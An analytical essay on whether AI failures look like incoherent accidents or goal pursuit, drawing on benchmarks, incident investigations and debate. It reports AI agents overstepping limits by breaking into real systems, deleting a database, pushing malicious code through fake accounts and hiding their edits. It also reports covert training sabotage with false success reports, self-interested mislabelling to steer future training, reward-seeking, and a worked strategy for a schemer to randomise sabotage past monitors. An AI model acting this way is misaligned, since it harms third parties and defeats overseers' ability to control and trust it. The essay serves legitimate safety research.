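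These figures also allow a rough calculation of error-incoherence. A case that a model solves once or twice in three attempts has a variance of 2/9, and one that it always or never solves has zero. In the two setups where the models worked over several steps, error-incoherence is between 0.19 and 0.31 for Luna and between 0.08 and 0.18 for Sol. Sol, the stronger model, made fewer errors, and its errors were more consistent. One would expect the opposite if more capable models increasingly failed as hot messes, but this is only one pair of models on one kind of task.

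*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* suggests the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of four models at answering questions with search tools, and also the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different action sequences in ten runs. Llama 3.1 70B was less accurate and averaged 4.2. Claude used at most two different sequences on 61% of the questions it usually got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. The two models come from different companies, so something other than capability may explain the difference.

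How consistently models fail also depends on the kind of task. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 cases in all five runs, failed one in all five and varied on the other 16, so its failures were mostly on cases it could sometimes pass. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found much more repetition when models had to follow tangled paths in images and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, whereas guesses would almost never match.

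Ambiguous requests make agents less consistent, as one would expect from Graham and colleagues' argument. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied in the details they entered, such as search terms. The average overlap in those details was 0.72 on clear tasks and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as helping a user prepare for tomorrow's meetings.

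On a common scale, vagueness and choice of model each account for roughly 8% or 9% of the variation in those details. Yagubyan concludes that clear instructions matter more for consistency than the choice of model, but bases this on effect sizes measured on different scales.

Much of this variation was also harmless. Differences in the details agents entered did not predict failure, but differences in the choice and order of tools did. Agents got 90% of runs right in the cases where their tool use was most consistent and 61% in the rest. Counting every difference between runs would therefore exaggerate how often an agent loses track of its task.

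### Why the results can point in opposite directions

These methods use different definitions of coherence, and each can give a good score to a model that few people would call coherent.

| Method | A model looks coherent if | It can still look coherent if |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | Its errors repeat between attempts | It merely lacks knowledge |
| 175 clear questions | Its answers to a question never conflict | It always gives the same bad answer |
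| Fitted utilities | One ranking plus noise predicts its choices | It often reverses close choices |
| Improved options | Improving an option never makes it less popular | It ignores the improvement |
| Outcome consistency | It always succeeds or always fails at a task | It can't do the task at all |

Two measures can support opposite conclusions about the same change. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 80% on every task. Outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.36, so the agent looks more consistent. Error-incoherence, which equals the success rate in this case, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent's errors look less consistent. Both calculations are correct. The conclusions differ because outcome consistency includes successful attempts, while error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the remaining error.

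Repeating one task also can't show whether an agent behaves coherently across different tasks, which is closer to what people usually mean by having a stable goal. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure consistency both within and across tasks, using about 9,000 attempts at software problems by six older agents. They recorded features such as how often an agent searched, edited or ran tests, and estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction of success. They then compared the patterns of these contributions between attempts.

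On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, an agent based on Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.35 for repeated attempts at the same task but 0.07 across all its attempts. An agent can therefore behave fairly consistently on each task without having a common approach across tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 and 0.83, respectively.

The size of the gap between the two agents is doubtful. The Llama agents ran on different software from some of the others, and the large difference between the groups disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the recorded features directly. A common approach to coding also isn't the same as a common goal. An agent with one firm goal might use very different methods on different tasks, so a test for stable goals would have to compare the outcomes the agent works toward as its circumstances change.

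## Failures observed in AI agents in 2025 and 2026

A benchmark records whether an agent failed, while a good incident report also shows what the agent was doing at the time. If agents mostly fail as hot messes, the reports should show them losing track of their tasks or doing things that serve no purpose, like an operator who reads poetry while the power plant melts down. If an agent was pursuing a goal, the report should instead show many steps that fit together and new attempts when a step failed.

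Hägele and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 that looks like an accident. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to make any changes. The agent deleted his company's live database anyway, then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore it. The deletion served no apparent purpose, but nobody appears to have run the same task again, so it isn't clear whether the agent would usually have made this mistake. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of the cause, because language models can give plausible but incorrect explanations for their actions.

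### Four break-ins during hacking exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They did say that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

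| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in at least one run deleted a user's account |
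| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside system after trying to give up the task |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents it found closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgment and identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task.

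The Mythos 5 run looks least like an accident. The model settled on its plan within about 70 actions, worked through a series of obstacles, and published the software more than 1,300 actions later. Throughout the run, it wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

Anthropic tested how seriously to take those statements. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it still acted against the target in roughly 45%, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was live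 on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those restarts the model looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. Anthropic restarted one of its runs too, and the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it merely reading data, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. All four runs had confused the same company with the fictional target. This is consistent error in the study's sense, but it came from a false belief about permission, and correcting the belief mostly ended the behavior. (Anthropic picked out these four runs because they had attacked the company, so they don't show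 how often the model made the mistake.)

The remaining two models seem to have been willing to stop. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The internal research model stopped its attack unprompted when it recognized the name of a real company. That was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts from that point. But when Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it give up without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

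Steady behavior within a run also doesn't prove that a model has a stable goal. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, just before it took a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of restarts if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A model single-mindedly pursuing a goal wouldn't stop for a reminder, so the behavior seems to depend more on the model's recent text than on a lasting aim.

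Such failures can still be hard to catch. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor, like Mythos 5, had apparently accepted the claim that everything was a simulation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

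The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the test against real people or organizations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

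In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

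AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. Nobody had told it whether or not to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended limits, which may have led the agent to try other routes. But the agent also went beyond those limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the worst run. Models on long tasks periodically summarize their work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions.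 When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, so its actions contradicted its stated judgment. That is incoherent in the ordinary sense, but it was very repeatable. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

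Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If the model's reasoning were merely muddled, some of its errors would be expected to support the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside UK AISI's investigation on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in UK AISI's simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues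 think this may be partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, its good behavior may not carry over to real work.

### Nine failures in 43 runs

For a single yes-or-no outcome, error-incoherence equals the success rate. By the institute's count, Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, so its error-incoherence is 34/43, or 0.79. On the study's scale, its error is mostly inconsistent.

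But the value would be 0.79 whether the agent had pursued its task steadily in each of the nine failing runs or had acted aimlessly and affected a real person by chance. In the worst run, the agent clearly acted with purpose. Differences between runs show that the agent didn't always fail, but not whether it was aimless when it did.

Anthropic later ran simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The scenarios varied, so treating them as repeats of one task gives only rough values, though they are still useful.

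| Model and test | Runs with a failure | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK test | 1 of 35 | 0.97 |
| Mythos 5, UK test | 9 of 43 | 0.79 |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's simulation | 31% | 0.69 |
| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's simulation | 33% | 0.67 |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's simulation | 82% | 0.18 |

Mythos 5 was close to a "hot mess" in the UK test but misbehaved almost consistently in Anthropic's simulation. The difference could come from the tests rather than the model, since Anthropic designed its scenarios to draw out bad behavior. The newer models look less consistent than Mythos 5 in the same simulation only because they fail less often.

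Error-incoherence also depends on where in a run the measurement starts. When Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the worst run from just before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked every time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. In that run, at least, the outcome seems to have depended much more on what led the agent to that point than on what it did once there. A measurement that starts at the beginning of a task can't separate these two stages.

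The 43 runs used two versions of the exercise, and some had the faulty instructions, so part of the variation came from the test. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A shared assigned task was enough for these copies of the model to cooperate, so the lack of a shared unwanted goal, which is supposed to make inconsistent failures less worrying, doesn't rule out cooperation.

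### Simulated workplaces

In the hacking incidents, the models overstepped while trying to do what someone had asked. Lynch and colleagues instead looked for cases where a model works against the people it is supposed to serve. They mention one real event, where an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Their own cases are all simulations, mostly with 20 runs per model.

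In one scenario, a model that runs experiments for an AI company has objected to a planned training run because it would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and managers have overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail, secretly made the training procedure ineffective, and reported success. It admitted this only when asked directly. The other eleven models interfered covertly once in a combined 220 trials, though most sometimes interfered openly.

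Over the same 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini's error-incoherence is 0.05 (almost perfectly consistent) if any interference counts as a failure, and 0.45 (about half inconsistent) if only covert interference does. In 12 of the runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real company.

In a scenario about fraud, the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked much more like a hot mess. The model works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 changed company records to protect him in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it recognized the fraud and refused to help, and in at least one it sent the misleading notice for him and later warned the investors without telling him. It is hard to explain both helping a fraud and exposing it as pursuing one stable goal.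 Other models were far more consistent. DeepSeek V4 changed the records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

The clearest evidence of purpose comes from a simpler experiment in which Claude models had to label transcripts of another model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the models were told that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would lead to this training, the rate fell to 3.3%. For Claude Mythos Preview, it fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

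Confusion about the transcripts can't explain that fall, because the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same. Without being asked to, the models chose labels partly for their effect on future training, and some wrote this in their reasoning. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts. Its answers varied between attempts but still served an identifiable goal, and error-incoherence cannot measure that combination.

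Results can depend heavily on what researchers count, as another scenario shows. Claude Opus 4.5, working for a fictional version of Anthropic, came to believe that the company had published a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter and the software blocked its attempt to contact outsiders, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count such coaching automatically, so they counted only direct leaks by the model. Opus 4.7 leaked in 3 of 20 runs, six other models leaked in one run each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, did not leak in any.

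### Evidence of reward-seeking

Several of these agents behaved as if completing the task mattered more than anything else. Reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader scores the results, is an obvious possible cause because it rewards completion. A model might learn from it to do what its developers want, or to do whatever earns a good score. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the two kinds of model would behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The same ambiguity arose in the platform game whose agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin.

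Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished between the two possibilities by changing what a model believed about its grader. They started with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained each version on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what they believed the grader wanted more often than the earlier versions did.

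This is a systematic change in what the model aims at, and it grew with training. It fits a wrong goal better than a hot mess, though preferring the grader's wishes in a staged conflict is far from single-minded pursuit of a score. The versions also all come from one model and differ in amount of training, not in size.

Training on more varied tasks wouldn't necessarily weaken such a preference, and might strengthen it. Knowing how to do one job helps only with that job, but every task in this kind of training has a grader, so a habit of seeking reward could help with all of them.

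Anthropic's evidence on the causes of its incidents is mixed. It ran a simulation to see whether its models would attack an outside company. Eight ordinary models never did, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking in training can lead to serious misbehavior elsewhere. But when Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, it found mostly mild examples, which became less common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a root cause.

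Anthropic prepared some exercises for Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but dropped them from the final version, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

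### Missing denominators

Case reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. Dividing its seven bad runs by 481 million would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because the model had no chance to do anything comparable in most of those transcripts. The UK test has a proper denominator of 43 runs. If those runs were independent, the rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but it would apply only to difficult hacking exercises with the safety filters off. Lynch and colleagues warn that they went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some.

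Incident reports probably also overrepresent purposeful failures. Breaking into a company or deceiving a maintainer takes many coordinated steps and leaves victims who may complain. An agent that strays from its task and achieves nothing rarely makes the news, unless it does great damage with a single command, like the one that deleted Lemkin's database. Aimless failures could therefore be far more common than they are in the reports.

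The cases also don't show how failures change as models become more capable. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 21% for the older Opus 4.6. But these models differ in training as well as ability, and only Mythos 5 was trained without exercises meant to teach it when to stop.

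## Arguments from the findings to future AI

Benchmarks and incident reports cannot show how AI systems much more capable than today's will fail, so Hägele and colleagues supplement their measurements with two theoretical reasons to expect inconsistent failures. They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its behavior will probably not correspond to "pursuit of any stable goal".

### The rarity of optimizers

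A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its current state according to a fixed rule. A language model fits this description while it writes, because the text so far determines the probabilities for the next token. An optimizer is an unusual dynamical system because each of its steps must lower the same score.

Hägele and colleagues point out that optimizers of a fixed score have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would practically never be one. They expect larger models to be harder to make into such optimizers, because a more capable model can be in more states and take more actions.

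A very simple system shows what the claim means. Suppose two quantities change at the rates

$$\dot x_1=a\,x_1+b\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=c\,x_1+d\,x_2$$

This system follows the steepest slope of some fixed surface only if $b=c$, and randomly chosen numbers are almost never equal. With 100 quantities, 4,950 such pairs would have to match.

But a system can reach an outcome reliably without being an exact optimizer. If a computer draws $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ independently from a bell curve centered on zero, a quarter of the resulting systems each settle at a single point wherever they start. This share shrinks quickly as the number of quantities grows, so the researchers are right that the constraint gets tighter. "Measure zero" still exaggerates the difficulty, because an approximate optimizer can be dangerous too.

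In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM called the argument vacuous and quoted a rebuttal by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. According to the rebuttal, systems that can produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers use training to push a model toward useful, goal-directed behavior rather than picking systems at random.

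Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was correct "and is the point", because developers have to work hard for almost any property they want. Given this concession, the argument doesn't predict much. It suggests that reliable optimization takes effort, but teaching a model the right goal does too, and the argument doesn't show which will progress more slowly.

RobertM added that AI companies are already making the effort, because they want systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. A commenter similarly argued that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" some in the industry hope to build would get nothing useful done unless the geniuses worked well together on long, complex goals.

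Sohl-Dickstein thought RobertM was confusing the error rate with the make-up of the errors. He wrote that companies work hard to reduce errors overall but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

That may be true of their intentions, but some training methods do reduce one kind of error more than the other. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If all the attempts fail in the same way, there is no better attempt to learn from. In a simple model, the pressure to improve on a pass-or-fail task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of the outcome, where $p$ is the success rate. Such training should therefore mostly remove inconsistent errors and leave many consistent ones, at least on tasks like those in training.

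A sufficiently capable system might also try to make itself more consistent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that this would be easier for an AI than for a person, because engineered systems are easier to modify than evolved ones. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that people may do something similar when they form organizations with a mission.

### How errors accumulate

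The other reason to expect inconsistent failure is that small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. If each step succeeds with probability $q$ and a single failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing $T$ steps is $q^T$. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

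The philosopher Toby Ord explored this model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. However far it has come, it has a 50% chance of completing another half-life of work without failing. Ord measured the half-life by the time a person would take to do the work.

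Ord later corrected this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The risk of failure appears to fall as a task continues, so agents do better on long tasks than the constant-risk model predicts and worse on short ones. An agent with a constant risk and a half-life of one hour would complete 6% of four-hour tasks and 84% of fifteen-minute tasks. With the same half-life but a falling risk, the figures might be 20% and 74%.

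Agents recovering from some mistakes could explain the falling risk, and so could differences between tasks. If an agent always fails certain tasks early and rarely fails the others, the tasks still in progress after an hour will mostly be ones it can do. Its errors would then be largely consistent, even though a chart of its success rate looks like random slips accumulating.

A bigger problem is that this arithmetic implies the opposite of the study's main result. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent with 99% reliability per step has an error-incoherence of 0.90 on a ten-step task but only 0.37 on a hundred-step task. If independent, fatal slips were the only cause of failure, errors would become more consistent on longer tasks, but Hägele and colleagues found that they became less consistent.

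The same problem can arise when errors have a size and direction. Suppose an agent drifts 0.01 units to the right at every step and also makes a random sideways error, typically of 0.1 units. The random errors partly cancel, so their variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the drift adds up, so the squared bias grows with the square of that number.

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
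|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Variance can make up most of the error on long tasks only if either the agent corrects its steady drift but not its random errors, or the random errors reinforce each other instead of canceling. Suppose an agent veers left or right at random on its first step and then keeps drifting the same way by 0.01 units per step. Its average error over many runs is zero, and its variance grows with the square of the number of steps, so its error-incoherence is 1 at any length.

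Language-model agents do seem to let early mistakes shape later ones. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), errors at different steps tend to occur together because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models did worse after seeing their own past errors. When the researchers showed a model only its most recent turns, it could keep going for longer. Prompting models to check their own work did not completely solve the problem. (Hiding the past is practical only when a task doesn't depend on what happened much earlier.)

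*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how this happens. An agent leaves out a filter or picks the wrong column early in a data analysis, and later steps reuse the result as if it were correct. The finished work can be "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". As the work grows longer, the agent makes local repairs instead of rechecking its assumptions.

### When correction works

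Errors don't have to accumulate over a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved a 20-disk puzzle requiring more than a million steps without a single error. If each step were 99.9% reliable and errors weren't corrected, the chance of doing this would be practically zero. Even a 50% chance without correction would require fewer than one error in about 1.5 million steps.

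MAKER sampled several answers for each step and chose one by voting. One version accepted the first answer to get a set number of votes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and all its wrong answers agree. If it accepts the first answer to get three votes, it will be wrong about once in 100,000 steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 99.9%.

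Voting works this well only if the model usually gets each step right. A few of MAKER's steps needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, which the researchers saw as a possible cause for concern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that majority voting improved one Gemma 3 model very little.

Outside a puzzle, noticing the mistake may be the harder part. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they can't see their first error and so can't go back, not because they make errors often. A separate model could watch for that error and stop the agent in time, but the same paper found that leading models often judged individual steps poorly, flagging too many or too few.

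This evidence supports the accumulation argument more strongly than the arithmetic alone does. It also changes the argument's prediction. An agent that builds on its first random mistake may behave steadily within each run but produce very different results from one run to the next.

### Lost context, missing information and wrong values

A March 2026 proposal on LessWrong argues that the study's "incoherence" combines three problems with different causes: lost context, missing information and wrong values. It suggests reminding agents of their instructions and letting them ask for more information.

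Under this proposal, lost context should cause most of the inconsistency on long tasks, since the other two problems should not get much worse with length. Researchers could try the two remedies and also trace which internal features influenced a decision. If the agent lost track of a warning, the feature representing it should be strongly active early on but have almost no influence at the end.

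The prediction is still untested. Anthropic's experiments with restarted runs support it slightly, because a reminder stopped Mythos 5 much more often when it was the last thing the model had read. But those experiments concerned one model's break-in, not the exam and coding errors in the study.

The three causes also don't always produce variance. If an agent loses track of a warning whenever a task exceeds a certain length, it will make the same mistake in every run, and the study would count it as bias. An agent that never checks for danger may be just as consistent. Distinguishing the causes helps in choosing a remedy, but finding one of them wouldn't show that a failure was inconsistent.

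The proposal recommends training agents on tasks where a distant or hidden piece of information makes a single action disastrous, rather than concentrating on reward hacking, as the researchers advise. SWE-bench offers little practice of this kind because its tasks provide good context and allow retries, and one careless step rarely has severe consequences.

### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

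The forecast of "industrial accidents" starts from the finding that variance makes up a larger share of error on longer tasks. It assumes that future systems will take on longer tasks, so that most of their error will be variance, and that variance means a system isn't pursuing a stable goal. On those assumptions, failures will look more like accidents than like a takeover.

Applying the findings to future systems assumes that a task's absolute length matters, rather than its length relative to what the model can handle. A task that is difficult for one model may be routine for its successor. The study provides some evidence for the assumption, because Qwen3 models of different sizes had similar error-incoherence when their reasoning was equally long. But those models had at most 32 billion parameters and were answering exam questions.

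Part of the forecast could also come true simply because future models make fewer errors. Graham and colleagues showed that, on exams with one-letter answers, the study's ratio rises toward 1 as a model becomes more accurate, so the few errors a future model makes could be mostly inconsistent.

Even if variance does dominate, that is little evidence of how dangerous the failures are. RobertM's hypothetical model with a variance of $10^{-3}$ and a bias of $10^{-6}$ has almost entirely inconsistent errors, but the small remainder may matter more. For example, in a million tasks, an AI system might fail 1,000 times through unrelated slips and once by pursuing a wrong goal. Slips make up 99.9% of its failures, but the one purposeful failure does more harm than all of them combined if it is more than 1,000 times as harmful as the average slip.

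Sohl-Dickstein's reply that this model would be "a much better position to be in" is somewhat persuasive when many copies are running. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one copy fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If instead a single event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each day triggers the same wrong goal in every copy, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 copies fail together.

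Rare, independent failures could do more damage as AI systems become more powerful, even if the systems' average behavior became steadier. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* compared this to insurance. A company that insures more people gets steadier results in percentage terms, but its worst possible loss grows.

An accident doesn't have to involve variance. A valve that sticks whenever the temperature drops may cause an industrial accident, though its fault is consistent. Behavior can also vary between runs without being accidental. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in most runs of the UK test but acted with clear purpose in the worst one.

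The forecast could also affect how organizations prepare. Kinne reads it as advice to prevent accidents rather than constrain misaligned goals, and argues that this advice doesn't follow from the measurements. Her reading has some basis in the paper, where the researchers suggest "greater focus on preventing unpredictable accidents" instead of only defending against coherent malicious behavior. One LessWrong commenter who accepts the forecast hopes that established industrial safety analysis methods, such as STPA, will reduce the risk. Because these methods identify unsafe interactions in a whole system, they could be worth using even if the forecast is wrong.

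### Models that hide their goals

RobertM's more serious complaint was that the study "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". A model with a hidden goal might show only unintentional errors while researchers are testing it. If those errors varied between attempts, the model would appear inconsistent but harmless.

Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures". It consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want.

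They are talking about different sets of situations. A model might behave well in all 1,000 test tasks, apart from a few random slips, but always sabotage its developers when it is sure nobody is watching. Its error-incoherence in the tests could be close to 1. If researchers could include the unwatched situations, they would find a large bias, as Sohl-Dickstein says. But they can't include them just by choosing the right formula, so high error-incoherence in testing offers little protection against such a model.

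A scheming AI might also have good reason to be inconsistent, because choosing at random can be the best strategy for avoiding detection. Suppose developers lose 1 for each run they check and 20 for each sabotaged run they don't check. If the AI sabotaged more than 5% of runs, they would do best to check every run, and if it sabotaged fewer, they would do best to check none. In this game's equilibrium, the AI sabotages 5% of runs, chosen at random.

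When sabotage is scored as failure, this AI's error-incoherence is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, even though its goal never changes and it calculates its behavior carefully. Real systems may be nothing like this AI, but the example shows that even a schemer's visible misbehavior need not appear as bias.

### Johnston's argument about capabilities and goals

David Johnston connected the measurements to the forecast more carefully than Hägele and colleagues did. He argued that if capabilities generalize further than alignment, a capable model with a wrong goal should usually fail consistently.

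Johnston considered a model that picks a goal at random and pursues it competently, which would produce inconsistent failures. He thought this arrangement was unstable, because a model that forgets what it was doing yesterday may pick a different goal today and achieve little, despite being capable of much more. On this view, inconsistent behavior is hard to reconcile with a powerful general ability to achieve things.

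If capabilities don't generalize further than alignment, a model's failures in new situations will mostly come from confusion. Nothing would make these errors consistent, since they could depend on chance or on unimportant details of the situation. High variance and low bias in a powerful model's errors are therefore some evidence against the more dangerous possibility that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

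The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the study's results are if confusion is the main problem than if competent pursuit of wrong goals is. Someone who considers the two equally likely, and thinks the results are 10% more likely if confusion is the main problem, should raise their estimate for confusion from 50% to about 52%. Johnston considered the evidence very weak, so an adjustment of that size seems appropriate.

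Johnston's argument is weaker for language-model agents than for the forgetful agent he describes. Language-model agents usually keep a record of their work and read it before each action. If one drifts into a wrong goal early in a run, its record can keep it on that goal until the end, while another copy, starting without that record, does something else. Picking a goal at random and then pursuing it steadily is therefore less unstable for these agents than for a forgetful one.

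### Consistency between runs and within a run

Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs. How steadily an agent acts within one run is a different matter, so there are four possibilities:

| Behavior within a run | Same result in every run (low error-incoherence) | Different results between runs (high error-incoherence) |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | Every copy pursues the same wrong goal | Each copy pursues a different wrong goal |
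| Aimless | Every copy wanders until it runs out of time | Each copy wanders and ends up somewhere else |

The paperclip maximizer belongs in the first cell of the table and the hot mess in the last. A low incoherence score could come from a paperclip maximizer or from an agent that always runs out of time, while a high one could come from a hot mess or from agents with different wrong goals. One run may be enough to cause a disaster if the agent has weeks to work and access to important systems.

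Sohl-Dickstein cited the result on length to support his claim that unwanted goals would differ between copies and over time. The study's data are relevant to differences between copies, because the researchers compared separate attempts, but the data do not show that a model changes its goal partway through an attempt. If early mistakes persist, as the research on long tasks suggests, longer attempts could differ more from each other while each one stays consistent throughout.

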